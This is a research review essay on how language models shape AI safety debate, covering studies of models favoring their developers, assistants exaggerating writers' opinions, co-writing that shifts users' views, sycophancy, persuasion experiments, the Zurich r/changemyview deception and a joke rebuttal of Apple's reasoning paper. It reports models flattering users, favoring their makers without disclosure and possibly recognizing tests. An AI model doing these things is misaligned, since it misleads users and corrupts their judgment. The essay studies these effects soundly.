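Models' answers also seem to favor AI as a field. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, had 11 models estimate salaries from job descriptions. Swapping an ordinary job title for an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in the matched pairs paid only 2.7% more. These higher estimates don't reveal a position on safety, because someone can think that AI is both lucrative and dangerous.

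Models favoring the company that made them is a more direct concern, since AI developers are parties to the safety debate. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They measured partiality on a scale where 0 means equal treatment and 1 means that a model is as favorable as possible to its own company and as unfavorable as possible to the others. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek 0.08, Anthropic 0.05 and OpenAI 0.04. They found no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. For each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model tested was the least partial. This may be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognizing a test.

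In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found similar favoritism in forecasts. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Three Claude models gave probabilities 2 to 7 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini leaned about one point against Google. In another test, a user quoted a post that doubted LLMs would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) and asked how likely they were to do so by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave probabilities about three points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, and usually didn't mention the company as a possible source of bias.

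The same study found that a model can be biased in its choice of research to cite, which may matter more to people writing arguments. A user with a dull but better-paid job offer asked for papers on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited one paper that tends to support taking such a job in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results may make other companies' models look better by comparison.

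Most of these biases are small enough that one researcher could reasonably ignore them. But if a hundred people ask the same model, the model's bias doesn't average out as their separate biases might.

None of these studies tested which alignment methods models favor. A preference for certain methods would matter because several AI companies publish safety research and depend on particular methods in their own products. Researchers could easily adapt Betley and colleagues' approach to test for one by describing the same method to a model several times and changing only the company named as its developer.

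### Shared sources are old, and agreement can be right

Safety researchers shared sources long before chatbots. They read the same textbooks and famous essays, and many follow the same few forum leaders. Goldman thought it extremely common for people in one field to have been influenced by the same third party. Even Kohli's ten human labels were worth at most about six independent ones, so it is fair to compare people who consulted the same model with people who influence each other in the ordinary ways, rather than with people who are perfectly independent.

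People usually know which essays are influential, so they can recognize and discount a comment that only repeats one. But an unlabeled comment based on a chatbot's answer looks like one person's own opinion. A model can also influence what people say on every topic they ask it about, while an essay mostly affects discussion of its own topic.

People might also agree because they are all getting closer to the truth. In that case, the debate could become both more accurate and more overconfident. Suppose five people are each right 60% of the time on their own, and a model is right 80% of the time. If they all copy the model, their shared answer will be right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for a majority vote of their independent answers. But a reader who takes them for five independent experts, each right 80% of the time, would be 99.9% sure of their answer.

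Agreement between models carries some information. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were right 91% of the time when they were unanimous and 63% when they were not. But nine independent models of similar accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong, while these were wrong in 9% of the unanimous cases.

### How to tell an echo from a discovery

Goldman's argument suggests testing whether people agree more often on true claims than on false ones. Researchers could ask people, with and without a model, to judge technical claims that unpublished experiments have already settled. If the people with a model agreed more often only when the claim was true, their agreement would be good evidence. If they agreed just as often on false claims, it would be little better evidence than the model's own answer.

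This won't work for extinction risk, because nobody can look up the answer. Kauk suggests checking whether models' risk estimates vary with their measured capabilities, and whether the estimates stay similar when developers leave published ones out of the training data. The existing results could mean that the models have some insight into what AI can do, or that they repeat what people have written. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, which might reflect insight. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written.

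Forums could use timing to help judge whether a model caused people to agree. If people recorded their views before consulting a model and already agreed, the model can't be the cause. If opinion shifted soon after a popular chatbot was updated, and no new result or argument had appeared, the chatbot would be the more likely cause.

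## Does drafting with a model change what the writer says and believes?

Even when a writer forms an opinion without help, a model drafting the text may state that opinion more strongly or give different reasons for it. The writer may then publish this version and come to believe it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on members of the public writing about politics or social media, and none of it comes from researchers writing about AI safety.

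### How writers come across to readers

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports three writing experiments with 2,939 British adults. Another 11,091 people judged the paragraphs from two of them. In the main experiment, 1,501 writers each responded to three political proposals by rating their agreement, listing their reasons as bullet points and writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. The writers edited the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose which version they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

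Writers edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. They had already written their own, so saving effort can't explain the preference. In about half of the cases where they preferred the model's paragraph, or a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

Readers didn't know a model might be involved. They rated the paragraphs on 29 measures. The comparison left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own version. The table shows some of the differences on 100-point scales.

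| How the writer or paragraph seemed | Change with a model's help |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their opinion | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Writers also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 measures. The models raised the apparent confidence of hesitant writers by 18.3 points but that of confident writers by only 2.6. In a technical debate, this would remove useful information because a hesitant tone helps readers decide which claims to check first.

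The effects were smaller when the model had more of the writer's own text. Across 20 of the measures, ratings changed by an average of 10.2 points when the model worked from bullet points and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. Writing a full draft first therefore seems to reduce these changes, but it doesn't eliminate them.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that the models made those impressions less accurate. The models therefore do not appear to have been correcting a tendency for people to sound less sure than they are. Writers who felt that the model had captured their opinion may have been right about the reasons it gave, but they seem to have overlooked the change in tone.

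### Why warnings and instructions failed

Writers disliked some of these changes when asked. On a 100-point scale of acceptance, they gave 80.8 to a model making their writing clearer and 35.0 to a model making their political views seem more extreme. They may have accepted the paragraphs because they didn't know about the exaggeration, so some of the 669 writers in the second experiment saw a pop-up warning, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the model's paragraph or preferred it. Marking the changes might work better, because a general warning doesn't show writers which sentence is exaggerated.

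The third experiment, with 769 writers, tested a fix to the model's output instead. With a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, extremity increased by 6.2 points rather than 7.4, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Röttger and colleagues had more success with reranking, in which the assistant wrote several paragraphs and software chose the one that best matched the writer's predicted position. They trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find a paragraph, and another to predict from the bullet points how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. Reranking cut the increase in extremity by 54.6%, to 3.4 points.

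Writers preferred the reranked paragraphs to their own only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without reranking. Reranking also removed about a quarter of the paragraphs' gains in clarity and apparent confidence, because paragraphs that readers see as extreme also tend to seem clear and confident to them. A company that sells a writing assistant has little reason to use reranking if it makes the product less popular, especially since readers found the more distorted paragraphs more persuasive. A research group that cared more about accuracy could still use it.

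The writers had little at stake, and a researcher with a reputation to protect would probably edit more. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may behave differently, but models from all three companies changed readers' impressions in similar ways.

### How a hedge can disappear

An invented example shows what a more confident tone could do to a technical claim. Suppose a researcher in interpretability finds a feature, a pattern of activity inside a language model that seems to represent some concept, and writes:

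> Switching off this feature usually made the two small models we tested lie less often about their instructions, but we tried only 40 prompts and haven't checked what else it changes.

Asked to improve the sentence, a chatbot might return:

> We identify a feature that controls deception in language models and show that switching it off substantially reduces dishonest behavior.

| The researcher's words | The model's words | What changed |
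|---|---|---|
| "the two small models we tested" | "language models" | A result about two models became a claim about all of them |
| "lying about their instructions" | "deception", "dishonest behavior" | One kind of lie became dishonesty in general |
| "usually made … less common" | "substantially reduces" | A usual direction became a large and dependable effect |
| "switching off this feature" | "a feature that controls" | The effect of one intervention became a claim about the main cause |
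| "only 40 prompts", "haven't checked what else it changes" | (nothing) | Readers can't tell how thin the evidence is, or that side effects are unknown |

The second sentence is shorter and easier to read, and the researcher might well feel that it expresses what they meant. But a reader could take it as evidence that the feature would work as a lie detector in a large commercial model. If another team found no such effect in a third model, their result would seem to contradict the paper, although the original sentence was not about a third model.

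Models can also make a text too cautious, and LessWrong's moderators complain about added qualifiers. Asking for narrower edits may not prevent either problem. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Abdulhai, White and others in which models changed the meaning of texts even when told to correct only the grammar. The safest check is to compare the draft with the model's version phrase by phrase, which uses up some of the time the model saved.

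### The case for accepting help

Clearer prose is a benefit because a reader who misunderstands an argument can't evaluate it. Readers in the main experiment found the assisted paragraphs clearer and much more informative, and the models helped most where the human paragraph was weakest. Some people struggle to put an idea into words but recognize it when they see it. If a model's draft states the reasons better than the writer could, it makes sense to use the draft and correct its tone.

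Non-native speakers may gain the most. Model assistance multiplied by 4.1 the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker. This is a distortion in one sense, but it could make debate fairer if readers would otherwise discount an argument because of the writer's English.

Models may also widen what researchers read. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), De Vaan and colleagues found that LLM-assisted papers cited more diverse sources than other papers, including more books. They couldn't tell whether the citations were appropriate, so the difference might partly reflect models suggesting works the authors hadn't read.

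### How suggestions change the writer's own opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, were the first to show clearly that a writing assistant can change what its user thinks about a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without AI help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

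People who wrote about social media with an assistant that favored one side were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that side. Some accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, and the effect was largest among the fastest writers, but it was still substantial among people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. In a survey afterward, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Each assistant moved opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, even when the suggestions went against their own views.

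In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues confirmed the effect on other subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, an assistant that favored standardized testing moved users' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than a list of the same arguments did (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). This suggests that writing with the assistant had an effect beyond the information in the arguments.

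Even the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggested text moved toward the assistant's view. These users selected themselves, but people who refuse suggestions probably disagree with them more often, so this selection would tend to hide a shift. The second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand and covered four subjects, including the death penalty and genetically modified crops. Opinions again moved toward the assistant's side, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterward reduced the change. Neither experiment tested whether the change lasted.

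Drafting with a model could change a writer's opinions in several ways. People may infer their opinions from what they write, or adjust them to avoid feeling inconsistent. The model's suggestions may also bring one side's arguments to mind more easily. Gradual persuasion seems less likely, because Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant affected people's writing from the first sentence.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked at the process more closely. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. In the interviews they identified three steps:

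1. A suggestion appears while the writer is pausing to think, and the writer stops to read it.
2. The writer asks whether they agree with it, and often keeps it if it isn't wrong.
3. The writer rewords it or adds a personal example, but usually keeps the underlying idea.

One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined their topic. Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything, but they did not control which ideas the assistant suggested.

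The logs fit this account. If a person saw any suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. Part of this association must come from people's influence on the suggestions, since the assistant continued whatever they had begun to write. But the suggestions must also explain part of it, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying while those with the favorable one wrote more about global connections.

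These assistants argued for one side on purpose, so an ordinary chatbot should change opinions less. Drafting with one would still affect a safety debate, because even a chatbot with no strong position has to raise some objections before others. A researcher who asks for a draft on the risks of a monitoring method will judge the risks it lists and may never think of others. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) points out that paid participants have less reason than real authors to check that a suggestion says what they mean, so the experiments may overstate the influence. But the paper also cites evidence that longer suggestions influence opinions more, and researchers often ask chatbots for whole paragraphs.

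### Does expertise protect researchers?

Expertise should help a writer spot a false statement in a draft, but Requarth (2026) argues in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* that this is different from noticing that one's view of the whole problem has shifted. He describes an experiment in which estate agents saw property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it.

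The comparison has limits, because researchers writing about their own experiments know what happened, while people valuing a house from a listing have no such knowledge. Most participants in the co-writing studies also had no special knowledge of the subject. Röttger and colleagues found that their main results held when they excluded writers who reported knowing little about an issue, but that experiment measured how writers appeared to others, and the remaining writers may not have been experts. Requarth says that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking changes. Safety researchers would be good subjects for such a study, because many have published their views on the same questions for years.

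### Praise and overconfidence

Even without introducing new opinions, a model can also mislead an author through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise users regardless of merit. An author who brings a weak idea to a sycophantic model may keep the idea and become much more confident in it.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains why this could happen even to a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks two rules equally likely: even numbers that rise by two, or any three even numbers. If the numbers go no higher than 20, 8 sequences fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second. The person mentions the first rule to a chatbot, which offers 8-10-12 as another example. If the chatbot had drawn the example at random from sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as likely under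 the first rule, and the person should become 99% sure of it. But if the chatbot chose the example to match what the person had said, the example is no evidence for the first rule, and a person who doesn't realize this will still become 99% sure of it.

Batista and Griffiths proved a more general result about groups of such people:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is the evidence people start with, and d₁ is the example the chatbot picks to suit each person's hypothesis. The result assumes that people propose each hypothesis in proportion to its probability given d₀. Each person tends to become more confident in their own hypothesis, but the group's average belief gets no closer to the truth.

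They tested the idea on 557 people who had three rounds to guess a rule, which was that all three numbers must be even.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 |

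GPT-5.1 without special instructions was about as unhelpful as a chatbot told to confirm every guess. This may be because it wrongly treated the game as a request for examples of people's own rules. More people dropped out when the examples were random, which makes the comparison less exact, but the gap is very large.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the more alarming predictions. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted than if they didn't. Of the 249 experts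 asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected people to move further apart.

The chatbot's answers evidently contained enough facts and counterarguments to outweigh the flattery. On questions with a correct answer, people became more accurate, so some of their added confidence was justified. A more sycophantic chatbot weakened the convergence, but people's views still didn't move apart. This is reassuring about extremism but less so about variety of opinion, because two researchers with opposite views who consult the same model may both drift toward its answer and feel surer of it.

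The two experiments differ in what the chatbot could offer. In the number game, it supplied only examples, so when those were biased, people had nothing else to learn from. An author who asks for evidence supporting a new theory is in a similar position, while one who asks an open question may get useful objections along with the praise.

Asking a model for criticism may reduce overconfidence, though people don't enjoy it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with different versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People who talked to a version told to put accuracy before agreement were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who got the default version, but no more likely to change it. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from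 the same versions, and feedback from the accuracy-first version did not lead to significantly better emails. Honest feedback might matter more for a research idea, which can be wrong in ways that an email complaining about headphones can't.

LessWrong has seen enough overconfident authors to list a suspected "LLM sycophancy trap" among its reasons for rejecting posts. In September 2025 a user called eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* for such authors. The typical author has no peer-reviewed work in the area, has used one model at length, and has received output calling the idea important. This often happens in AI, among other fields. The post recommends giving the idea to a different model in a fresh account, without saying whose it is, and deciding beforehand how much weight to give the answer. It then recommends making a prediction that could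 fail and testing it. The test matters more, since a second model could fail to detect the same error.

Eggsyntax also said that a model's involvement isn't enough reason to dismiss an idea, which is more clearly right now that models can do much more research than they could in 2025. In the post's comments, one reader described feeling "crushed and humiliated" on recognizing their own project in the list of warning signs. The experts this reader contacted never replied, so the reader decided to prepare a paper for peer review, where someone would have to evaluate it properly. The reader warned that people with sensible ideas might give up, which is a risk of telling every such author that they are probably wrong.

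## Do model-written arguments persuade readers, and for good reasons?

An argument can change a reader's mind because it contains good evidence, or because it is fluent, long or hard to check. Most persuasion experiments measure only how much opinions change, not which of these caused the change. Nearly all of them recruited members of the public to read about or discuss politics and other public controversies. The best-documented case in technical debate is from 2025, when many readers mistook a joke paper, written largely by Claude, for a serious refutation.

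### Conversations with a model

In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading, so these people seem to have changed their minds for good reasons. But the model always argued against the conspiracy theory, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have been as good at talking people into one.

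*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans held short online debates against another participant or GPT-4, which could argue either side. Some of the opponents, human and GPT-4, were given personal details such as the participant's age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants moved toward their opponent's position were 81% higher than against a human opponent without them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage. The human opponents were paid participants with a few minutes to write, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would do against a specialist. But a model arguing on a forum could find plenty of personal details in a user's old posts.

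The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Instructions to fill the conversation with facts and evidence worked especially well. The researchers also fact-checked 466,769 claims the models made and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

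This result makes it harder to separate persuasion by evidence from persuasion by style. People evidently respond to specific factual claims, as one would hope, but they do so even when some of the claims are false. A long list of such claims looks like strong evidence to a reader who has no time to check them.

### Are more distorted texts more persuasive?

Single paragraphs can persuade too. Röttger and colleagues tested this on 7,996 British readers, using pairs of paragraphs from their writing studies. Each pair expressed one person's opinion, with one paragraph written by that person and the other by a model. Readers rated their agreement with five political proposals, before and after reading a paragraph for each. For one proposal, the paragraph was an irrelevant control, for example about coral reefs. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinion 1.41 points further than the human ones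 on a 100-point scale.

The size of this advantage depended on how much the model had changed readers' impressions of the text and its writer. The AI-assisted paragraph moved opinion 2.87 points further in the 200 pairs with the largest changes, but there was no significant difference in the 200 pairs with the smallest changes (p = 0.88).

Röttger and colleagues selected these pairs from existing ones and did not assign the amount of distortion at random, so the result does not show that distortion itself persuades people. Their distortion measure averaged changes on 20 scales, including how clear and informative the paragraph seemed, and models changed impressions most where the human paragraph was weak. The high-distortion group therefore probably contains many poor paragraphs that a model turned into decent ones. These rewrites may have persuaded readers by giving reasons that the human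 version left out or explained badly, which would be a benefit.

The AI-assisted paragraphs also made readers trust the writer more. In another experiment, 802 readers each got 20 pence per round and chose how much of it to send to a paragraph's writer. The researchers told them the writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers sent 1.56 pence more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs, and the difference was again largest where the model had changed impressions most. On a forum, this extra trust could go to someone who can't defend the argument they posted.

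### Better petitions with the same results

Texts that seem more persuasive don't always achieve more. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The tool became fully available in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before it reached Australia in December 2023. The researchers compared how petitions changed there with how they changed in Australia over the same period, to rule out trends that affected all four countries.

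Access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words (49%) longer and raised its reading level by a grade and a half. The average similarity between petitions also rose by 23%. Independent raters found petitions written with access to the tool about 0.9 standard deviations more persuasive than earlier ones.

Yet access to the tool didn't make petitions more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3). Access could have raised the share by about one point at most. The share with at least ten signatures didn't improve either. Writers whose second petition came after the tool's release did worse with that petition than with their first. Other returning writers also did worse the second time, so this comparison doesn't show that the tool did harm.

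Corpus and colleagues suggest three explanations. The tool may have improved the prose without adding substance, and petition titles did become less specific. Readers may have suspected AI and lost interest, though Change.org didn't tell them that petitions might be AI-written. Or petition creators may have felt less attached to a petition they hadn't written themselves and shared it less. The last explanation seems at least as likely as the others, because petitions depend heavily on their creators to promote them. If it is right, the result has little to do with how readers respond to an argument.

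A finding more relevant to debate is that petitions raters judged well written and persuasive were more likely to succeed before the tool arrived, but afterward this relationship weakened or even reversed. Good prose had probably been a sign of effort, as it once was for arXiv's moderators, until anyone could generate it from a short description. Fluent forum posts may likewise stop persuading readers as they become common, even posts by people who write well without a model.

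### The r/changemyview experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated comments, but researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,000 of them over several months starting in November 2024.

When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, they said the accounts had posed as ordinary users and some had invented personal histories. One claimed to be a victim of rape, another a trauma counselor, and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a separate model first guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their earlier posts. The researchers falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

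The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that the comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. The researchers said they had checked each comment before posting it and argued that the public needed to know how easily models could manipulate people. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university's ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment immoral and illegal.

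The claim of a three- to sixfold advantage deserves little weight. The paper never went through peer review, and the human comments included short remarks and halfhearted attempts, while every comment in the experiment was a full attempt to persuade. The invented identities are a bigger problem. If a supposed trauma counselor describes what happens to victims of abuse, readers may reasonably defer to that experience. The deltas they award then measure how well the lie worked and are weak evidence of the quality of the model's reasoning.

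The experiment provides good evidence, independent of its comparison with human comments, that model-written comments could go unnoticed for months on a forum devoted to argument. This may not apply to LessWrong, which screens posts with a detector. Repeating the study there or elsewhere would require people's consent.

### "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a group at Apple published a paper that many people took as proof that language models can't really reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. Two of the puzzles became the center of the dispute:

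- Tower of Hanoi: the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves and 15 disks take 32,767.
- River Crossing: pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

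The models' accuracy fell to almost zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the correct algorithm for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a reply dated June 10, argued that the experiments were at fault. Its first author, "C. Opus", was Claude Opus 4, with Anthropic listed as its affiliation. The human author, Alex Lawsen, gave his affiliation as Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research.

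| Objection in the reply | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution | Correct for six or more pairs, but the models mostly failed from three pairs |
| Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write | Correct for the largest puzzles, wrong for those where failure began |
| Models chose to stop writing and could have continued | Partly correct |
| Models could write a program that solves 15 disks | Plausible, but it tests a different skill and the reply reported too few trials |
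| Two of the puzzles belong to classes of very hard computational problems | One claim appears wrong and the other doubtful |

Apple's researchers made an embarrassing mistake by including unsolvable puzzles. They used a boat for three people in all the larger puzzles, and six or more pairs can never get across with that boat. They gave the models a zero for not solving these puzzles.

The argument about length was much weaker. It relied on a formula for the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model would need to solve Tower of Hanoi with N disks:

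T(N) ≈ 5(2^N − 1)² + C

Here 5 is the number of tokens per move and C is a constant. The square comes from assuming that a model must write out the full list of moves again at every move. Apple's prompt asked for a full list in the final answer and for each solution the model considered along the way, but not at every move. Writing the eight-disk solution once takes about 1,300 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. The formula gives about 325,000 tokens, which would make the puzzle impossible, yet DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. The reply also miscalculated the limit from its own formula. It gave seven or eight disks, close to where the models had failed, but the formula allows at most six within 64,000 tokens.

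Shojaee and colleagues later added a response to their critics. They pointed out that in Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, long before the model could run out of space. They removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusions. They described the larger River Crossing puzzles as having a different structure and did not plainly admit that those puzzles had been unsolvable.

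In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer couldn't be the problem, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. It solved River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when a solution existed, but those puzzles used a boat for four, which makes even large ones easy. It had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. These results support the objection about unsolvable puzzles but only part of the objection about length. The study was not an exact replication, because Apple had tested other models.

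### How a joke became a refutation

Lawsen said afterward that the reply was a joke full of errors and that watching it go viral was "kind of scary", according to The Decoder. Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) contains a longer passage that appears to come from Lawsen's own Substack account. In it, Lawsen says he realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him about regularly having to review conference submissions of roughly this quality. The reply he had intended as "obvious satire" was apparently indistinguishable from papers that people submit in earnest.

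By then the reply was hard to retract. The technology site Fudzilla presented the reply's objections as a serious case against Apple. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that people were still sharing the reply as if it were real after Lawsen's admission. Marcus had a stake in discrediting the reply, because he had earlier called Apple's paper a possible "knockout blow" to language models, but a September 2025 version of the study by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues supports his complaint. About three months after the admission, it still names Lawsen as the leader of those defending the models.

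AI safety specialists also came across the reply. Lawrence Chan of METR, which tests what AI systems can do, posted *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) on the Alignment Forum in June. Chan had rerun some of Apple's tests and independently explained that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible. He also found that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would often say that the task was too long, give the correct algorithm and then produce a wrong answer without working through it. This supports the reply's claim that models sometimes stopped working through a puzzle rather than making mistakes along the way.

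Chan's post listed the reply among the works that had exposed problems with Apple's paper. He later added a note calling the reply "quite sloppy" and disputing its claims about how computationally hard two of the puzzles are. So Chan, a knowledgeable reader who had studied the same experiments, cited the reply before he noticed, or at least before he mentioned, several of its errors. Readers who had not studied the experiments would have been less likely to notice them.

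The number of critics may also have persuaded people. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the software developer Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen so many well-reasoned rebuttals that he didn't think Apple's paper was worth digging into. He didn't mention the joke paper, and there were good rebuttals. But a busy reader who counts rebuttals will count a bad one too. The rebuttals were also not all independent, since Chan's rebuttal and the joke paper both include thanks to the same researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, for comments.

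Some readers changed their minds for a good reason, since they were right to stop trusting Apple's results for six or more pairs. But the reply gave no good reason to dismiss the failures on smaller puzzles, and its one strong objection probably made the weak ones more believable. The model's fluent prose was part of the problem, but Apple's paper also contained a serious error that Apple could have caught by checking whether the puzzles had solutions.

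### How to test what persuades specialists

Specialists can check an argument that the public has to take on trust, but doing so may take time. The blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes an article in *Physics Letters B* that was based on work by GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim took some time to conclude that it was nonsense. He is only one critic, but if he is right, the journal's review missed the problem.

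An experiment modeled on the Apple episode could measure how well specialists separate good objections from bad ones. Researchers would choose a less famous paper with a known flaw and give each specialist a critique containing only the valid objection, only plausible but invalid objections, or both. If specialists respond to evidence, the invalid objections should barely affect their confidence in the paper, whether presented alone or with the valid one. If the combined critique persuades specialists most, they are responding partly to the amount of criticism.

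Researchers could isolate the effect of fluency by having a model polish an argument and asking independent experts to confirm that the reasons and stated certainty are unchanged. Each reader would then see either the rough or the polished version. The polished version might persuade more readers by helping them understand the argument, which would be legitimate, so the researchers should also test comprehension. If both groups understood the argument equally well but those who read the polished version believed it more, style would be the likely cause.

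Studies should also have models argue for false claims. Suppose a model raises specialists' confidence in a technical claim by 10 points if the claim is true and by 8 points if it is false. A study that used only true claims would report a large gain in accuracy, even though the specialists could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The conspiracy experiment has this limitation because the model argued only for the side the researchers thought was correct. Claims that unpublished experiments have already settled would suit this test too.

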